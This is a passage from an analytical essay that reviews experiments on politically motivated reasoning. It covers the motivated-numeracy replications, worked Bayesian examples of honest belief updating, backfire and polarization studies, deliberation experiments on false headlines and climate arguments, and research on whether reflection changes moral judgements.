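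Kahan and Peters argued that the early failed replications had used small convenience samples that did not represent ordinary Americans. To answer this objection, Stagnaro and colleagues confirmed with one of the original authors that their panel was representative enough, preregistered the study and recruited twice as many people as the original. They kept the original counts in the table and used a nine-question numeracy test. Each participant saw a table about one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes.

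Numeracy improved accuracy by almost the same amount whether or not the answer suited people's politics (regression coefficients of 0.111 and 0.110). On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was slightly the reverse of the original result. Less numerate people were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them, compared with 2 points for more numerate people, though the difference between these gaps was not statistically significant. Only taxation resembled the original result, and its result was not significant either. With fewer than 500 people per topic, chance could easily produce one result in each direction. Several confidence intervals in the paper do not fit their estimates and look like misprints, but the estimates are consistent with one another.

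This table summarizes the experiments for which the comparison is clearest.

| Experiment | Participants | Topic | Biased reading? | More bias among the numerate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 Americans | Gun control | Yes | Yes |
| Ballarini and Sloman | 66 students | Several | Yes | No |
| Connor and colleagues | 746 people, mostly British | Immigration | Yes | No |
| Lind and colleagues | 1,015 Swedes | Refugees and crime | Yes | No, less |
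| Hutmacher and colleagues | 417 Americans, mostly Republicans | Mask mandates | Yes | No |
| Maguire and colleagues | 1,114 Democrats and Republicans | COVID-19 | No | No |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 Americans | Five policies | Yes | No |

Gustafsson and colleagues also conclude in their 2025 review of this research that the bias has replicated but the larger bias among numerate people has not.

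### Why the experiments disagree

Sample size explains some of the disagreement. Researchers measure the bias by comparing people who face a welcome answer with people who face an unwelcome one. To test motivated numeracy, they have to measure the bias separately in more and less numerate people and subtract one estimate from the other. Each estimate uses half as many people, and the subtraction combines their errors, so the margin of error doubles. Detecting an effect of numeracy as large as the bias therefore takes four times as many participants as detecting the bias, and detecting an effect half as large takes sixteen times as many.

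By this reckoning, Connor and colleagues had little chance of settling the question. They planned for 1,600 participants but could afford only 746. They calculated that they could reliably detect an effect of numeracy only if it explained about 0.8% of the variation in answers, but the bias itself explained only about 0.5%. The study by Stagnaro and colleagues is far more informative. Its margin of error was about 4 points for the bias, so it would be about 8 points for the difference in bias between the more and less numerate halves. That is precise enough to make a 20-point increase in bias with numeracy very unlikely, but not an increase of three or four points.

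Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they report, because only unusually large estimates reach statistical significance. The original effect could be real, and the estimate of 20 points could still be several times too high.

The samples also differed in numeracy, with average scores of 41% in the original experiment, 65% in the mask study and 77% in Connor's. When most people score near the top, the test can't distinguish people who are good with numbers from those who are very good, and there are few low scorers to compare them with. This ceiling effect matters because the original experiment found that numeracy made a difference mostly at the top of the scale. A ceiling effect can't explain the result of Stagnaro and colleagues, who used a nationally representative sample and a nine-question test.

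Gustafsson and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which participants got easy, intermediate or difficult tables on several political topics. People did better on the easy tables, but the bias was only slightly smaller, and it was as large among more numerate people as among less numerate people. This is a weaker test of motivated numeracy than it looks. Kahan and colleagues expected numerate people to use their skill to avoid a tempting mistake, but in one of the difficult tables the simplest shortcut gave the right answer. The table had 25 and 7 in the first row and 32 and 18 in the second. The shares are 78% and 64%, so someone who looked only at the first row and noticed that 25 is more than 7 would be right.

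How people answer when they cannot solve the table may matter most. Suppose that 20% of less numerate people and 60% of more numerate people can solve it, and that they all answer honestly. Of the rest, half guess in line with their politics and half are misled by the raw counts. When the right answer fits their politics, 60% of the less numerate get it right (20% by solving the table and 40% by guessing), as do 80% of the more numerate. When it doesn't, only the people who solved the table get it right, which is 20% and 60%. The partisan gap therefore shrinks as skill rises, from 40 points among the less numerate to 20 points among the more numerate.

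Now suppose that nobody guesses and that, as Kahan and colleagues proposed, people who can solve the table do so only when the tempting answer is unwelcome. When the right answer is welcome, 20% of the less numerate and 60% of the more numerate find it. When it is unwelcome, nobody does. The gap therefore grows with skill, from 20 points among the less numerate to 60 points among the more numerate.

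If a third of people on both sides behaved in this selective way and the rest behaved as in the first example, the gap would be 33 points at both levels of numeracy. Researchers would find a clear bias and no effect of numeracy, as Stagnaro and colleagues did. I made up these numbers, and nobody has shown that the two effects cancel out in practice. But the example shows how the result could change with the difficulty of the table and the participants, even if everyone's motives stayed the same.

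When a study finds that partisan bias does not rise with numeracy, some numerate people may still reason selectively, but too few to make numerate people more partisan on average. In the study by Stagnaro and colleagues, more numerate people were better at reading unwelcome data but were still about as biased as everyone else. Their accuracy also depended on their prior beliefs about the policy.

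## Can honest updating from different starting beliefs explain the pattern?

The effect of prior beliefs that Stagnaro and colleagues found points to a general objection to research on motivated reasoning. Opposing partisans start with different beliefs about the facts, so they may judge the same study differently even if neither side wants a particular result.

Honest updating from different starting beliefs seems to explain much of what researchers had taken to be an effect of sophistication. It does not explain everything, because people's politics still appear to affect their reasoning after researchers account for prior beliefs.

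### One study and two honest readers

Suppose that a study is either reliable or worthless, and that readers cannot tell which. A reliable study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and a worthless one gets it half the time. Anna and Boris both think there is a 70% chance that the study is reliable. Anna thinks it is 90% likely that a certain gun law reduces crime, and Boris thinks it is 10% likely. The study finds that the law does not reduce crime.

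If the claim is true, the probability of this result is 0.22, the sum of 0.07 for a reliable study that erred (0.7 × 0.1) and 0.15 for a worthless study that was wrong by chance (0.3 × 0.5). If the claim is false, the probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.22/0.78, or about 0.28, for both readers. Anna's odds fall from 9 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1, and Boris's fall from 1 to 9 to about 1 to 32.

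The result also changes how reliable each of them thinks the study is. Anna expected a reliable study to support the claim, so she now suspects that this one is worthless. By her estimate, the chance of getting this result was 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 0.78 = 0.276, and the chance of getting it from a reliable study was 0.7 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.126. Her probability that the study is reliable is therefore now 0.126 / 0.276 = 0.46. The same calculation gives 0.79 for Boris.

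| | Anna | Boris |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true, before reading | 90% | 10% |
| Claim is true, after reading | 72% | 3% |
| Study is reliable, before reading | 70% | 70% |
| Study is reliable, after reading | 46% | 79% |

Both readers moved away from the claim, and the gap between them narrowed from 80 points to 69. But they now disagree by 33 points about the quality of a study they had rated identically. An experimenter who asked only about the study would see the same pattern Lord, Ross and Lepper found when students rated research on the death penalty.

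Kahan treats people's ratings of evidence as a guide to the likelihood ratio they assign to it. In this example, the ratings differ but the likelihood ratio is the same. Anna would make a mistake only if she used her doubts twice, first lowering her trust in the study to 46% and then using that lower figure to reweigh the result. She would end at 81% instead of 72%. Kahan objects to this confirmation bias, but her rating of the study would not reveal whether she had made this mistake.

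The example also suggests how skill could widen disagreement without motivated reasoning. It takes some thought to see that a surprising result casts doubt on the study behind it. A reader who misses this will keep rating the study at 70% whatever he thinks of the claim. If skilled readers notice it more often, they will disagree more about the study.

### Why the usual experiments cannot isolate a motive

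The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised this objection in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019). Many researchers had explained the partisan divide over climate change by saying that people reject information that contradicts what they want to believe. Druckman and McGrath argued that the evidence fits another theory equally well, in which people try to form accurate beliefs but disagree about which evidence is credible. A conservative who distrusts climate scientists will discount their reports whether he is protecting his identity or honestly thinks they are unreliable. Druckman and McGrath did not claim to have ruled out motivated reasoning.

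Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, explain what goes wrong in the two most common experimental designs. In one, which they call outcome switching, researchers describe the same methods to all participants but vary whether the conclusion suits their politics, as in Kahan's experiment with the reflection test. In the other, researchers attribute the same information to either a friendly or a hostile political source.

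Random assignment shows that switching a study's conclusion or a proposal's party backing caused the difference in people's judgements. It shows that motivation caused the difference only if the switch changed nothing else that matters, and it usually changes something else that does. Reversing a study's conclusion changes both whether a reader likes it and whether it fits what she already knows. Telling a Democrat that Republicans back a proposal may make her want to oppose it, but it also gives her a clue about what the proposal contains.

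Kahan designed his paradigm to measure politically motivated reasoning by comparing the weight people give the same evidence when it suits their group and when it does not, regardless of where their beliefs end up. This addresses the simplest version of the prior-belief problem, but not Tappin and colleagues' version, in which the weight itself depends on what the person already believed.

One of Kahan's replies is the geoengineering experiment, in which his team changed what was at stake for pro-market readers without changing the climate evidence. I think this is his best evidence, but it is open to a similar doubt. Someone who suspects that scientists exaggerate warming to justify regulation might honestly trust them more after learning that some are working on remedies that need less regulation.

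His other reply concerns where prior beliefs come from. If people have spent years crediting whatever suits their group, their prior beliefs will already match its position. Their judgements of new evidence will then agree with their prior beliefs, but only because the same motive produced both. Kahan calls that correlation spurious. He may well be right that many people acquired their beliefs this way, but how someone came to a belief does not settle how they reason now. A woman may have picked up her scepticism about climate change from friends, without any evidence, and still weigh the next study as honestly as Anna does.

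### What remained of the sophistication effect

Researchers can at least ask people about their beliefs on an issue beforehand and control for them. *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021), also by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, did this in three studies that used the standard design. In effect, it compared people who held the same factual beliefs about an issue but belonged to different political groups.

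Political identity still clearly affected how people judged the evidence, but the researchers found no evidence that sophistication increased that effect. They did find, fairly consistently, that more sophisticated people's judgments depended more on whether the evidence fitted their prior factual beliefs, as the example of Anna and Boris would suggest.

Controlling statistically for prior beliefs may hide part of the effect of identity. On the website of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan doubted that many ordinary people define themselves by ideology, and described political outlook as a decent proxy for the group ties that do matter to them. If a party label is a rough measure of those ties, a person's specific belief about climate change may reveal something about those ties that the label misses. Part of the effect of identity would then show up as an effect of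 belief. The 2021 paper therefore removes much of the support for the claim that sophistication magnifies politically motivated reasoning, but it does not refute the claim. The paper itself concludes only that clear evidence is currently lacking.

A different approach is to calculate what an unbiased person would believe and measure how far people depart from it. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) recruited 501 Americans online and showed them 16 political statements from fact-checking websites. Half favoured the Democrats and half the Republicans, and half of each set were true. One was that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under President Trump, which was true at the time. Participants gave the probability that each statement was true and then saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew to be correct two times out of three. Later they judged every statement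 again.

Under Bayes' rule, someone who thinks a statement is 60% likely and then sees TRUE should double her odds, from 1.5:1 to 3:1, and end at 75%. People who did better on a seven-question version of the Cognitive Reflection Test tended to end closer to the correct figure. The rank correlation between score and error was about -0.2, and it was weaker when error was measured by the ratio between a person's figure and the correct one. A second study with 1,004 people gave similar results.

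Compared with low scorers, people who scored high on reflection moved further on news that suited their party than on news that did not, and this difference was statistically significant in both studies. But in the first study, it was mainly the low scorers who departed from the benchmark. They moved too far on unwelcome news and not far enough on welcome news, as if biased against their own side, while high scorers mostly avoided this error. Without a benchmark, a researcher could easily have reported that reflective people were more partisan.

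I would hesitate to apply this result to gun control or climate change. The statements had a partisan flavour, but Tappin and colleagues say that none concerned an issue as entrenched as those. Real evidence also gives a clever person methods to criticize and gaps to fill, which a bare TRUE or FALSE does not. And in the second study, the benchmark used participants' own estimates of how accurate the messages were. On Kahan's account the bias lies in the weight people give to evidence, so such a benchmark could hide some of it.

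There is also evidence of a motive that prior beliefs do not explain. Before the 2016 American presidential election, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay asked 900 people which candidate they wanted to win and which they expected to win, to separate wishes from expectations. People then saw evidence about the likely result, and changed their forecasts more when it favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not it agreed with their earlier forecast. Tappin nevertheless calls the evidence for bias from desires and identities "relatively undiagnostic", and judges the evidence on sophistication similarly, in the thesis that includes this experiment, *At the Intersection of Moral Psychology and Belief Formation* (2018).

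### Do people harden against unwelcome facts?

An honest reader may discount evidence against her view, but if she thinks its source is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the evidence should never make her more confident in that view. Finding that people do become more confident would therefore count heavily against honest updating.

Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler seemed to have found such evidence in *When Corrections Fail* (2010). They gave people news articles about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 American invasion. Conservatives whose article included a correction became more likely to believe that Iraq had them. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect, and it became one of the best-known findings about political misinformation.

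Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for a backfire effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). In five experiments with more than 10,100 participants, they tested corrections on 52 topics, many chosen because partisans would be expected to resist being corrected. No correction backfired. On the whole, people moved towards the facts, including facts awkward for their own side.

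Guess and Coppock looked for the same reaction to evidence and arguments about policy. They call it backlash when evidence for a policy leaves people less favourable to it than they would have been without the evidence. Their experiments on the death penalty, gun control and the minimum wage compared randomly chosen groups and found no backlash. The averages could still hide a few people whose views hardened, and some estimates were imprecise. But experiments of this size should have detected hardening if it were common among people with strong views.

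People also seem to respond to arguments from a source they have been told to distrust. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that trade deficits make a country poorer. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points among participants who were not warned about bias. It fell by 0.86 points, about 70% as much, among those warned that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The warned participants also argued back more, which DiGiuseppe and Robison see as a sign of motivated reasoning, although someone who honestly expects errors would do the same.

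People can move towards the facts in an experiment without giving up a political position. Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood reported in 2020 that fact-checks of Donald Trump made his supporters' factual beliefs more accurate but barely changed their opinion of him. In a 2021 review, Nyhan concluded that backfire does not explain why false political beliefs last. He argued that they last because the effects of corrections often fade, or because people hear the false claims again from politicians and media they trust.

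### How honest people can move apart

Anna and Boris moved in the same direction because they started with the same opinion of the study. If two people disagree about the source, honest updating can push them in opposite directions.

Suppose a state newspaper accuses an official of taking bribes. A loyal citizen thinks there is a 90% chance that the paper is honest, in which case its accusations would point the right way 80% of the time. A dissident thinks there is a 90% chance that the regime uses the paper to remove honest officials, in which case its accusations would point the wrong way 80% of the time. Each gives the other's theory a 10% chance. Before reading the accusation, the loyalist thought the official 60% likely to be guilty, and the dissident 40%. After reading it, the loyalist should think guilt 81% likely, and the dissident 19%.

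In *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014), Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp worked out the general conditions under which rational people can move further apart after seeing the same evidence. If the evidence bears directly on a claim and people agree about how, they must all move the same way. They can move apart if they disagree about some further factor that affects what the evidence means, such as the honesty of the newspaper reporting it. The paper applies this analysis to several experiments that psychologists had cited as proof of irrationality, and reports a new one in which people tended to move in the directions the theory predicts. It shows that polarisation alone does not prove bias, but it cannot show that the people in any given experiment held the background beliefs that would make their responses rational.

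Disagreement about sources can also spread from one topic to another. Anna now thinks the study is 46% likely to be reliable, and Boris thinks it is 79% likely. Suppose the same researchers, whose work is either all reliable or all worthless, publish a result on a new question where both readers start at 50%. Anna should then think the result is 68% likely to be true, and Boris 82%. They would disagree about the new question only because they had disagreed about gun laws.

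Honest updating may help explain the political divide over COVID-19. *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* (Pennycook et al., 2021) found a wider divide in the United States than in the other two countries, although all three faced the same virus. Among Americans, scepticism about COVID-19 correlated with distrust of mainstream news outlets and trust in conservative ones, which suggests that the two sides were working from different information. But the correlation does not show which came first, because sceptics may have chosen outlets that agreed with them.

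The philosopher Kevin Dorst goes further in *Rational Polarization* (2023), arguing that predictable shifts in opinion can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is unclear how one ought to respond to it. People can often predict such shifts, for instance when they join a group of like-minded activists. On the standard view, a rational person cannot expect her opinion to shift in a particular direction, because if she expects to be more convinced tomorrow, she already has a reason to be more convinced today.

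His illustration is a word puzzle. Someone tosses a fair coin and, if it lands heads, shows you a row of letters with gaps that can be completed to make a word, such as GA_D_N. If it lands tails, the letters you see fit no word. Suppose you find the word half the time when there is one. If you find it, you know that the coin landed heads, and if you don't, you should lower your estimate of heads. A perfect reasoner who knew her own success rate would lower it from 50% to 33%. Over many tosses, her estimate would be 100% a quarter of the time and 33% otherwise, which averages 50%, so her estimates would not drift.

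Most people don't know how much to infer from failing to find a word, since there may have been one they should have seen. If their confidence in heads drops only to 45% when they find no word, it averages about 59% overall, so they drift towards heads. They are still closer to the truth on average than if they had ignored the letters, with a mean squared error of 0.18 instead of 0.25. A person given puzzles where a word means tails would drift towards tails. Dorst reports an experiment in which searches like these pushed people's opinions apart.

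He thinks that looking for flaws in a study is similar. Finding a flaw is clear evidence against the study, while finding none tells you little, because you may have missed one. Taber and Lodge's knowledgeable students spent longer on arguments they disliked, and on this view each search could have made them more accurate even as the searches together made them more partisan. It is less clear whether greater skill would make them more partisan still. A skilled critic finds more flaws, but she also learns more when she finds none, because she would probably have caught any that existed.

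Critics can object that the player in the puzzle could keep score. After enough rounds she would know that she finds half the words, and a rational person would then lower her confidence to 33% when she found no word. Dorst's defenders can answer that people rarely learn their score in politics. The two sides disagree more deeply about whether a rational person can be unsure what her own evidence supports. Dorst's model requires that she can be, while many Bayesian theories assume that she cannot. A practical objection is that the model does not explain why people choose particular studies to search for flaws. An honest reader may scrutinize a study because its result surprised her, but a reader who hates the result will scrutinize it too.

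### Why honest disagreement can last

If prior beliefs and trust in sources explain most of the pattern, sophistication can keep a disagreement going without anyone reasoning in bad faith. Knowledgeable people tend to have firmer beliefs and more definite opinions about which sources to trust, and both make a single new study less persuasive.

Honest readers should still agree eventually if they keep getting evidence from independent sources that they trust. If Anna reads three studies by unconnected teams, each with the same starting chance of being reliable and each contradicting her claim, her confidence falls from 90% to 72%, then 42%, then 17%. If all three come from one team, whose work is either all reliable or all worthless, her confidence falls only to 39%, because the whole series may be worthless. A test could use this difference to separate the two explanations. Independent sources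 should move an honest partisan much more than repetition by one source, whereas someone protecting an identity should resist both.

The remedy would also differ. If people reject an unwelcome fact out of loyalty, it may help to make the fact less threatening, as the geoengineering article did. If the cause is distrust, they need sources that both sides have reason to believe, and teaching them to reason better may achieve little. Honest reasoning can also lead people away from the truth. The loyal reader of the state newspaper updated correctly given his beliefs, but if the regime really was using the paper to remove honest officials, he ended up further from the truth than he began.

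## Does thinking harder change convictions or only defend them?

People given more time to think in experiments usually make judgements closer to what they already believe, but their party affiliation does not influence those judgements more. On factual questions this often makes their judgements more accurate, because much of what people believe is true. Reflection alone seldom changes a moral conviction, though teaching and discussion sometimes do.

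### Reflective people and false news

Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Lazy, not biased*, compared two explanations of why people believe false news stories. If people reason to protect their political identity, as Kahan holds, those who reflect more should be more likely to believe false stories that suit their side. If reflection helps people notice errors, those who reflect more should believe fewer false stories, whichever side the stories favor.

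In January 2017, 802 Americans rated the accuracy of 15 true and 15 false headlines and took a seven-question version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. A second study of 2,644 people used 12 of each. The table shows the correlation between people's scores on the test and their belief in false headlines that favored their preferred candidate.

| Participants and headlines | First study | Second study |
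|---|---|---|
| Clinton supporters, pro-Democratic false headlines | -0.25 | -0.20 |
| Trump supporters, pro-Republican false headlines | -0.08 | -0.14 |

Kahan's theory predicts positive numbers. All four are negative, though the -0.08 is too small to distinguish from zero. Reflective people were also better at telling true headlines from false ones, whichever side the headlines favoured. When Pennycook and Rand compared individual headlines, they found that reflective people rated implausible ones lower and plausible ones higher, regardless of how well the headlines suited them politically.

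Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021), in *Beyond "fake news"*, extended the test to hyperpartisan headlines, which slant real events, and again found no sign that reflective people were more easily fooled by their own side. But *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* (2020) reports that the tendency to rate headlines as more accurate when they suit one's politics was stronger among reflective people. Both results could hold, because a reflective person might reject false stories from either side and still accept true ones more readily when they favor their own.

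None of these studies made anyone reflect. People who do well on the reflection test also tend to know more and have different first impressions, so their advantage may not come from thinking harder.

### Two answers to the same question

The two-response method avoids this problem by having people answer the same question twice. They must give the first answer quickly while holding something in memory, which leaves little capacity for reasoning. They can take as long as they like over the second. Because researchers compare two answers from the same person, differences between reflective and unreflective people cannot explain the result.

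Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, used this method with political headlines. Participants had to memorize a pattern of five dots in a grid and say within seven seconds, the average reading time, whether a headline described something that had really happened. They then saw the headline again without the dots or the deadline. A separate group answered only once, with no restrictions. This experiment had 1,012 participants, and another 623 judged politically neutral headlines in a pre-test.

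With time to think, people believed fewer false headlines and about as many true ones. The odds that someone would call a false headline accurate fell by roughly a third, if the model's coefficients have their usual meaning. This happened whether or not the headline suited the person's politics. People rated politically congenial headlines as more accurate, but by the same amount in their quick and considered answers.

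Compared with the group that answered once, people in a hurry were less willing to believe true headlines that went against their politics. Time to think therefore made people more willing to believe these headlines, which is the opposite of what Kahan's theory predicts.

The experiment found no change in the partisan gap, but it could have missed a fairly large one. The margin of error for the change was about 0.17 on the model's scale, and the gap itself was only 0.21 for false headlines. The finding about false headlines is firmer, and a smartphone study from 2026 supports it. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, people judged real-world headlines as they appeared during the day, and a seven-second limit raised belief in false news but not in true news.

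### Arguments about climate change

Headlines contain little for a clever partisan to argue with, so Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, used paragraph-long arguments from a website that collects both sides of public debates. In two experiments, with 1,007 and 1,266 Americans, participants rated their agreement with six arguments from 0 to 100. Three supported the case for human-caused climate change and three opposed it. Some participants had 28 seconds to respond while remembering a dot pattern, and others had no restrictions.

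The researchers also asked participants whether they believed that humans were changing the climate, to separate this belief from party loyalty. Most Republicans in the sample believed it. The table shows how much more or less people agreed with the arguments against climate change when they were free to deliberate.

| Group | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Believers in human-caused climate change | -8.1 | -8.5 |
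| Deniers | +13.2 | +10.1 |
| Republican believers | -6.2 | -5.9 |
| Republican deniers | +14.3 | +13.8 |

Republicans who had time to think moved in opposite directions, depending on what they already believed. After the researchers accounted for prior beliefs, party affected people's ratings about as much when they had time to think as when they were rushed, so party loyalty seems to shape first impressions more than the reasoning that follows. The estimates for deniers are imprecise because they made up only about 15% of participants.

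Deliberation made no clear difference to ratings of the arguments for climate change, which people were more likely to have heard before. A further experiment with 4,733 people confirmed that thinking strengthened the effect of prior beliefs mainly when an argument was unfamiliar. Bago and colleagues see this as indirect evidence that people were not defending their beliefs, since people who were would also resist familiar arguments. But someone who has heard an argument many times may already have a rebuttal and not need extra time to think of one. The researchers acknowledge that their data cannot show whether people were honestly trying to judge the arguments or rationalizing, and prefer the first explanation because it is simpler.

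The headline and climate experiments are easier to reconcile if deliberation mostly means checking a new claim against what people think they know. Most invented news stories conflict with what most people know, so checking exposes them. An argument that global warming is natural agrees with what a climate change denier already believes, so checking makes it more convincing. In the climate experiments, deliberation moved people towards their prior beliefs, and towards the truth only if those beliefs were true. Neither set of experiments found that deliberation moved people towards their party's position.

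### Considering the opposite

If reflection consists of checking claims against existing beliefs, it will help more when people also have a reason to doubt those beliefs. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tried to give them one in *Considering the opposite*. In their death-penalty experiment, people judged research more evenly after imagining that it had found the opposite. In their other experiment, participants tested an impression of someone's personality, for example that she was an extravert. People doing this tend to ask questions, such as what she does to liven up a party, that an extravert and an introvert would both answer in ways that seem to confirm the guess.

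"Considering the Opposite" (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested two ways of getting people to consider possibilities that conflicted with their beliefs. Some participants were told to do so, and others received materials that made those possibilities more obvious. Both approaches reduced bias more than an instruction to be fair did. Most people probably think they are being fair already, so that instruction gives them nothing to do differently, but they can act on a specific question, such as whether they would accept a study's method if its result had gone the other way.

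The technique has also worked with professionals. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked experts to estimate a value after showing them a suggested figure. People's estimates usually drift towards such a figure, an effect called anchoring, but the estimates of experts who first listed reasons why the figure was wrong drifted less.

Considering the opposite corrects a double standard in how people weigh evidence, but they have to be willing to do it, and it doesn't change their starting beliefs. A climate change denier who does it will judge the next climate study more fairly but may still end up far from the truth.

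### Answering to other people

Another way to improve people's thinking is to make them justify their views to someone else. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) showed in an experiment with 325 people that the effect depends on what they know about that person. Participants gave their views on affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to defend their answers to a liberal participant, a conservative one or one whose views they did not know. Half wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and half did so afterwards.

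The researchers scored these thoughts for complexity. A low score went to someone who wrote only that capital punishment was barbaric, and a higher score to someone who weighed the victims' claims against the risk of executing an innocent person. The results fitted three predictions:

- People who knew their audience's views, and had not yet committed themselves, shifted their own position towards that audience.
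- People who did not know the audience's views, and had not yet committed themselves, thought in a more complex and self-critical way, as if anticipating objections.
- People who had already taken a position spent most of their effort justifying it.

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the wider research and reached a similar conclusion. Accountability is most likely to produce self-critical thinking when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain how they reached their judgement to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. When people know the audience's views, they tend to conform to them. Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck that accountability "virtually always influences how people make decisions, but it's not always good" (Beck, 2017).

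Few workplaces meet these conditions, because employees usually know what their superiors and clients want to hear. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasize the information that was most acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

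### Reasons and moral choices

Researchers can check whether someone has misjudged a headline, but they have no agreed correct answers to moral questions. They can ask only whether people change their minds and whether what changes them seems relevant. In *Is Reflective Reasoning Supposed To Change Your Mind?*, Byrd counts both adopting a new belief and adopting new reasons for an old one as a change of mind, and notes that reflection can also make a belief more extreme.

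Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, gave people moral dilemmas with two options. After choosing, participants read reasons for their choice, reasons against it or both, and chose again. Those who read only opposing reasons switched a little more often than those who read only supporting ones, but people usually kept their choice whichever reasons they read. They also rated the reasons for their own choice more highly. The first choice predicted the final one much better than the reasons did.

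The same method gave similar results on public policy. In *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization* (Stanley, Henne and colleagues, 2019), 3,001 Americans read eight reasons on each side of a debate about fracking, animal testing, drone strikes, the gold standard or standardized tests. The researchers chose topics less heated than gun control, expecting people to be more open to persuasion. Most still kept their positions, and many of those who did grew more confident in them.

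That last result is weaker evidence of entrenchment than it seems, because it leaves out everyone who switched. Suppose reading the reasons raised or lowered people's confidence at random. Some of those whose confidence fell would change sides and drop out of the comparison. Average confidence would then rise among those who remained, even though nobody had reasoned in a biased way.

Keeping one's choice is not necessarily a mistake either. A dilemma is hard because there are good reasons on both sides, and participants may have considered those reasons before they chose.

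### Do people reason only after they have decided?

In his 2001 article *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case that people usually reach a moral verdict by quick intuition and then look for arguments to support it, as a lawyer would for a client. His main example was a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using two kinds of contraception, and are glad they did. Most people say this was wrong and mention dangers such as birth defects. When an interviewer points out that the story rules these out, many admit they cannot give a reason but keep their verdict, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding.

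*A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) offers a less damning explanation, that people may condemn such acts because the acts could easily have caused harm, just as they condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely. In the paper's experiments, participants who thought harm more likely judged the acts more harshly, and drawing attention to possible harms made judgements harsher. On this account, people had a reason that the interviewer didn't accept.

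When convictions do change, reasons may have little to do with it. Rehren (2020) asked people for the same moral judgements at different times and found that reasons could not easily explain why their answers changed.

Professional philosophers are trained to reason about moral dilemmas, but their verdicts can still depend on how the cases are presented. In 2015, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested them on variants of the trolley problem, in which one can save five people from a runaway trolley by causing the death of one. The order of the cases affected philosophers' verdicts as much as those of other academics. Philosophers were also no less affected than other academics by whether a choice about a deadly disease was described in lives saved or lives lost. Neither specialist expertise nor a forced delay, with encouragement to consider other versions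 of the case, reduced these effects. In an earlier study by the same researchers, the order of the cases even affected which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards, so some of them had apparently fitted their principles to verdicts that depended on that order.

Schwitzgebel and Jonathan Ellis argued in 2017 that rationalization is probably common in academic philosophy. By rationalization they mean favouring a conclusion because of something that has little bearing on its truth, such as self-interest, and then searching for and judging arguments with a bias towards that conclusion. They think the habit has some benefits, but that philosophers would reason better with less of it.

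### When moral arguments work

Other experiments show that reflection can change moral judgements. In 2012, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene gave people a story much like Haidt's along with either a strong or a weak argument that the couple had done nothing wrong. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one did, but only when they had time to think before answering. People who were only defending an intuition would have no reason to find the stronger argument more persuasive. But this experiment, like the test of motivated numeracy, compares differences between groups, so it needs a large sample to be reliable.

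Reflection can push people towards different moral theories. In another experiment, Paxton and his colleagues found that people who took the Cognitive Reflection Test first were more willing to harm one person to save several. According to PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski found that thinking about the reasons for a choice made people more sensitive to moral norms, such as rules against causing harm. The researchers did not control which reasons people thought about, and these may matter more than the amount of thinking.

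The best evidence that moral argument can change behaviour comes from an experiment published in 2020 by Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Each student read an article, attended a 50-minute discussion and could also watch a video. Afterwards, 43% of those who studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the others.

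The researchers also collected 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among students who had studied meat, the share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, but it stayed at 52% among the rest. Students have less reason to try to please a teacher when they buy lunch than when they answer a questionnaire. The researchers could not say whether the article, the video or the discussion was responsible.

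Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, also found that teaching changed students' moral views, which they attributed to less reliance on intuition. This is in some tension with the finding that professional philosophers are still susceptible to order effects, though a course may change what students think about meat without making their judgements any steadier.

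### Lazy critics of their own arguments

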